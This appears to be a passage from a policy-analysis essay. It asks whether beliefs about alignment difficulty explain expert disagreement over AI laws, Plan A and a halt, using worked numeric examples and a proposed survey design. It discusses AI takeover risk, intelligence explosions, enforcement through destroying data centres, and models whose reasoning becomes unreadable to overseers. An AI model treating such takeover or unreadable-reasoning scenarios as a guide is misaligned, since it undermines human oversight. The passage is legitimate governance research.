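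Two experts with identical beliefs about alignment can disagree about how much a law would reduce risk because they expect different things to happen without it. Suppose both think the risk is 10% if the law never passes, 5% if it passes after the first serious accident, and 4% if it passes now. One is sure that an accident will come in time and that the government will respond by passing the law, so she thinks passing it now reduces the risk by only 1 percentage point. The other is sure that the government will never pass the law unless it does so now, so he thinks the reduction is 6 points. A survey can remove this difference by telling participants what to assume would happen otherwise, for example that no government passes a new AI law before 2040, whatever happens.

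## Is alignment difficulty the cause of the disagreement, or does it travel with other beliefs?

Even if a good survey found that people who think alignment is hard expect less from mandates, their view of alignment might not be the reason. They might also believe that AI will improve very suddenly, that governments can't enforce complicated rules, that agreements between rivals soon collapse, or that attempts to manage a danger this large nearly always fail. Any of these beliefs would lower their estimate of what a law can achieve, and each can also make alignment look harder.

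### Four rival explanations

If AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within months, researchers have little time to notice that a method is failing, and legislators have little time to respond. Suppose two people both think alignment needs a median of two years' work once researchers have advanced systems to study. One expects six months between those systems and AI capable of a takeover, while the other expects five years. In the time model, alignment has a 27% chance of success on the first person's timeline and a 65% chance on the second's. The first person will probably say "very hard" if asked loosely how hard alignment is. A licensing law that takes 18 months to pass would arrive a year after takeover-capable AI on the first timeline, but three and a half years before it on the second. So the person who calls alignment very hard would also expect less from the law, even though the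 two agree about how much work alignment needs.

A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends Plan A, wanted more attention to domestic regulation and less to a deal with China. He thinks the team underrates this criticism largely because they expect superintelligence so soon. Kokotajlo rejects the suggestion that they accept fast progress uncritically, and points to his forecasting record.

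Doubts about enforcement can also affect beliefs about both alignment and governance. Someone who thinks large organisations are usually clumsy will expect companies to apply safety methods badly and officials to apply laws badly. Friedman's case against Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, hardly depends on alignment. The plan needs governments to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although much of the core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also argues that China is good at directing industry but bad at independent auditing, that the United States has the opposite strengths, and that the plan assumes each country will be good at both. He would start with narrower steps such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and better domestic regulators.

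The same doubt can lead to a much more drastic policy. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario imagines an American safety agency with 200 staff. The agency has to work out whether an Indian company's new technique has quietly made its model smarter, while also handling complaints about a data centre that harms fish. He doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. But he trusts governments to control physical objects such as chips and chip factories, so he suggests dismantling the supply chain that produces them.

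Similarly, people who believe that agreements don't last expect less uninterrupted time for safety research and see less value in any rule that needs other countries to cooperate.

The remaining possibility is that a general outlook produces both answers, the one about alignment difficulty and the one about governance. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like himself, who don't. If it would be, a small error in alignment could be fatal, and no inspector could restrain the system afterwards. If it would be more like a very capable company, alignment can be imperfect and ordinary law still has some force. Suppose this outlook correlates at 0.6 with each answer and nothing else connects the two. The answers will still correlate at 0.36, and a survey of 85 people could reliably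 detect a correlation of 0.3.

General pessimism is easier to test as an explanation, because a pessimist should doubt every policy. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work, but he thinks a full halt "has a shot". That counts against pessimism as an explanation of his views, but not against Lee's explanation, since someone who thinks superintelligence would be unstoppable has reason to favour a policy that prevents anyone from building it.

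### Plan A against a longer halt

Plan A lets regulated development continue towards superintelligence in 2040, while Plan S stops it indefinitely. Supporters of both plans think an unrestrained race is very dangerous and want the United States and China to police each other's chips. Since they agree on so much, their reasons for choosing different plans help test the rival explanations.

Eli Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that a deal would last. He puts the risk that it dissolves or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. If the deal collapsed after three years, he argues, researchers under Plan A would already have used better AIs for a lot of alignment work, while Plan S would have gained time but much less research. He adds that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.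 By his own account, a different view of how long deals last could change which plan he prefers, even if his view of alignment stayed the same.

Friedman reports the authors' own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, Lifland's five-year figure would grow to 58–64% over ten years. The two estimates are consistent only if a deal becomes more stable with age, with a total risk of 13–20% across years six to ten. If a halt has to last thirty years, the deal would have a 5–8% chance of surviving that long at the constant rate, but a 21–29% chance if the risk stayed at the lower level after year five.

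Secret projects are another, apparently weaker, reason to doubt a long halt. A commenter under Mowshowitz's review, apparently one of the authors, estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, compared with about a 50% chance that the deal fails or weakens.

The time model shows how the length of the deal interacts with alignment difficulty. Suppose under Plan A, AIs triple the pace of alignment research, but building them carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Under a halt, people do the research without these AIs and run no such risk. If the deal holds for thirty years, Plan A uses ten of them and the halt uses all thirty. The table gives the chance that alignment succeeds without a catastrophe along the way.

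| Illustration: median work needed | Plan A, deal lasts 3 years | Halt, deal lasts 3 years | Plan A, deal lasts 30 years | Halt, deal lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 68% | 84% | 93% |
| 10 years | 43% | 30% | 62% | 68% |
| 100 years | 13% | 6% | 27% | 30% |

Plan A is better than the halt in every row if the deal lasts three years, but worse in every row if the deal lasts thirty. Making alignment a hundred times harder lowers all the figures but doesn't change which plan is better. Someone who believes AIs can't help with alignment, however, would find Plan A worse in all six comparisons, because it would run the 10% risk without getting any extra research. So two people could agree that alignment needs a century of human work and still choose different plans, because only one of them thinks AIs could do most of that work.

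One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement traces the disagreement to the difficulty of alignment. He guesses that he considers alignment "way harder" than the authors do, and says humanity may be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. He would use a long halt to make people more intelligent, for example by genetic methods, and leave the problem to them. The author who replied didn't address the guess about alignment. He said that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years even if everything went extremely quickly, and that smarter people might simply race faster.

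Beliefs about how hard alignment is and how long an agreement can last both affect this exchange. The critic wants decades because he thinks alignment is very hard, but a plan that needs decades is worth little unless the agreement lasts that long.

A separate discussion, about MIRI's proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, produced a list of possible cruxes between a global shutdown and Plan A:

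- whether a superintelligence under Chinese control would be much worse than one under a democracy's control;
- whether the political situation could deteriorate badly over thirty years, for instance because a country suddenly withdraws;
- whether AIs well above today's level, but not yet superhuman, could do useful safety research while people still controlled them;
- how likely current alignment plans are to fail.

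The participants also considered whether an AI that took over might leave humanity alive with a small share of the universe's resources, but largely agreed that this wouldn't affect the choice.

A supporter of Plan A called political deterioration "the main thing", because agreements like it often broke down in his group's war games. He was willing to make concessions to China if they made alignment more likely to succeed. But he thought that rejecting Plan A requires a very strong version of the belief that current alignment plans are doomed. Beliefs about alignment difficulty could therefore still determine whether the most pessimistic people support the plan, even if they aren't what separates most of the participants.

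The person who drew up the list doubted that the plans differ much. MIRI's treaty would create an international body that could let development resume once someone made a convincing case that it was safe. The supporter of Plan A answered that such a body would then be running something like Plan A, and that in the meantime the treaty would slow useful safety research on current kinds of AI.

Some people prefer a halt because they expect little from regulators. One argued that Plan A requires officials to keep making subtle judgements about which systems are safe, while an ordinary government might manage to enforce the rule "don't train new AI". This person could think alignment is only moderately hard and still choose Plan S. Low expectations of licensing among people who favour a halt can therefore come from their view of alignment or their view of governments.

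### What happens if the pause breaks down?

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that Plan A could be more dangerous than no deal if it broke down. The plan restrains improvements in software while countries keep building data centres. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as at the start of the deal, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks. In 2040 it could take a day or less.

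Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators had banned them from using. A country that broke the deal could start using all of these at once. This makes the deal less stable, because a government that fears a rival might break it has a reason to break it first.

Some of the speed-up may be exaggerated. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that certain experiments take a week however much computing power a laboratory has, so researchers can't compress a year of trial and error into a day. Even so, an intelligence explosion that took two months would leave governments very little time.

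Davidson connects the objection to how dangerous people think AI is without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10% because no such explosion would otherwise have happened, the extra computing power could create one. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 48% chance of breaking down, removes three fifths of the risk if it holds, and halves humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it breaks down.

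| Illustration | Risk without the plan | If it holds | If it breaks down | Overall risk with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 75% | 30% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Optimist | 10% | 4% | 55% | 28% |

The plan lowers the pessimist's risk by 17 percentage points and raises the optimist's by 18, although they agree about how well it works and how long it will last. The optimist would gain only if a breakdown left the risk below about 16.5%. The pessimist's gain and the optimist's loss reverse the pattern that the simple claim predicts for mandates. If the pessimist starts from 75% because alignment is hard, then the difficulty of alignment makes a fragile agreement worth trying.

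The paper's main answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other would cut off the violator's chips and destroy its data centres.

Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres and expect to lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both countries' chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and these might make up most of the physical economy by then. The United States might also have already copied its best models elsewhere.

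The threat is credible only while leaders remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of takeover. An expert estimating how long the deal will last therefore has to predict what future presidents will believe about alignment. An election could change the estimate even if the expert's own view of alignment stayed the same.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of limiting chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later if this went badly, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy valuable data centres to change course. He admits a serious drawback, which is that more efficient models may reason in a form that people can't read, whereas very large ones can reason in readable text. Models with unreadable reasoning are probably harder to align.

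In reply to other commenters, the authors give another reason for preferring growth in computing power. Better algorithms can leak to secret projects, but such projects can't easily acquire millions of chips. Davidson acknowledges this problem and is unsure which approach is safer. His choice depends on which kind of progress is easier to align and on whether a deal can hold, so his views on alignment and governance can't be fully separated.

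### How much of a disagreement does one belief explain?

One way to separate connected beliefs is to ask people to suppose that one of them is different, which happened by accident in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies carry on much as they have. He argued that regulating AI research while letting it continue would barely help. He also feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make rules about data centres useless. His low opinion of regulation could have come from his estimate of the risk or from this fear.

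When someone then asked him to suppose that only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, he still put the chance of extinction within three years at 95%. Stopping the algorithm from spreading would remove little of the danger he sees, so his pessimism seems to depend mostly on what a superintelligence would do, whoever ran it.

The same idea lets us measure a crux numerically. Suppose an expert assigns probability p to alignment being hard, and expects a policy to lower the risk by h percentage points if it is hard and by e points if it is easy. The policy's expected leverage is then ph + (1 − p)e. Aisha and Ben are two imaginary experts who disagree about a licensing law.

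| Illustration | Chance that alignment is hard | Reduction if hard | Reduction if easy | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 80% | 1 point | 10 points | 2.8 points |
| Ben | 20% | 2 points | 12 points | 10 points |

Their estimates are 7.2 points apart. If Aisha adopted Ben's 20% and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise to 8.2 points, closing 75% of the gap. If Ben adopted Aisha's 80%, his would fall to 4 points, closing 83% of it. Alignment difficulty is a crux for both of them. The rest of the gap remains because Ben expects slightly more from the law in either case.

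Carla and Dev would look almost the same in an ordinary survey.

| Illustration | Chance that alignment is hard | Reduction if hard | Reduction if easy | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 2 points | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| Dev | 20% | 9 points | 10 points | 9.8 points |

Carla also thinks alignment is hard and expects little from the law, but her low estimate comes mostly from her doubts about enforcement. Suppose she expects 10 points from a well-enforced law and a quarter of a point from a badly enforced one, and gives good enforcement a 20% chance, while Dev gives it 90%. If she adopted Dev's 20% on alignment difficulty, her estimate would rise only to 2.8 points, closing 8% of the gap between them. If she instead adopted his 90% on enforcement, it would rise to about 9 points, closing 90% of the gap.

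The measure can also depend heavily on whose mind changes. Suppose a law lowers the risk by 12 points if alignment is easy and officials enforce it well, and otherwise achieves nothing. A pessimist gives each condition a 20% chance and an optimist gives each 80%, and both treat the conditions as independent. The pessimist expects the law to lower the risk by about half a point, and the optimist expects 7.7 points. If the pessimist became as hopeful as the optimist about alignment alone, only 20% of the gap would close, because the doubts about enforcement would remain, but if the optimist instead became as doubtful as the pessimist about alignment, 80% would close. If a study calculated the measure in only one direction, the same belief could appear to be a minor detail or the main cause, depending on the direction.

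### A survey that would settle the matter

Researchers could collect these numbers by asking each respondent for the four estimates described earlier (the risk with and without a defined rule, if alignment is easy and if it is hard) and for the probability that alignment is hard. They would need a fixed cutoff between easy and hard. For example, alignment might count as hard if solving it would take more than ten years of work at today's scale, and as easy otherwise.

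The researchers should combine the risks before calculating a relative reduction. In the earlier example, a rule lowered the risk from 10% to 5% if alignment was easy and from 60% to 55% if it was hard. For someone who gives hard alignment an 80% chance, the overall risk falls from 50% to 45%, a relative reduction of 10%. Averaging the two relative reductions, weighted by the same probabilities, would give 17%, which is too high because the average gives too much weight to the easy case, where there is little risk to remove.

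To test the rival explanations, the survey should also ask each group of respondents about one rival belief. One group might estimate the risk if the rule is enforced well and if it is enforced badly, another if progress is sudden and if it is gradual, and a third if agreements last two years and if they last twenty. Two possibilities for alignment and two for the rival belief make four futures, so each person would give eight risk estimates and the probability of each future. The researchers could then calculate how much of the gap would close if people exchanged beliefs about alignment, and how much if they exchanged the rival belief instead. They should compare the averages of large groups, because two individuals may disagree so little that the percentages become meaningless.

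Asking the same people about an enforced halt would help test whether a general outlook explains their answers. Someone who is gloomy about everything should expect little from either policy, while someone who doubts only that officials can recognise an aligned system should expect much more from the halt. The supporter of Plan A in the discussion of MIRI's treaty said his group was trying to survey respected thinkers on how the chance of solving alignment rises with years of extra time. Their answers would show how much they think a delay would help if it happened, but researchers would still need to ask how long they expect it to last.

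Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how people change their minds. The researchers could check by giving half the respondents, chosen at random, strong new evidence about alignment and the rest evidence about something unrelated. If Aisha's answers describe her thinking correctly, her estimate of the law's leverage should rise by 0.9 points for every 10 percentage points that the evidence lowers her probability that alignment is hard. Carla's estimate should rise by only 0.1 points for the same change.
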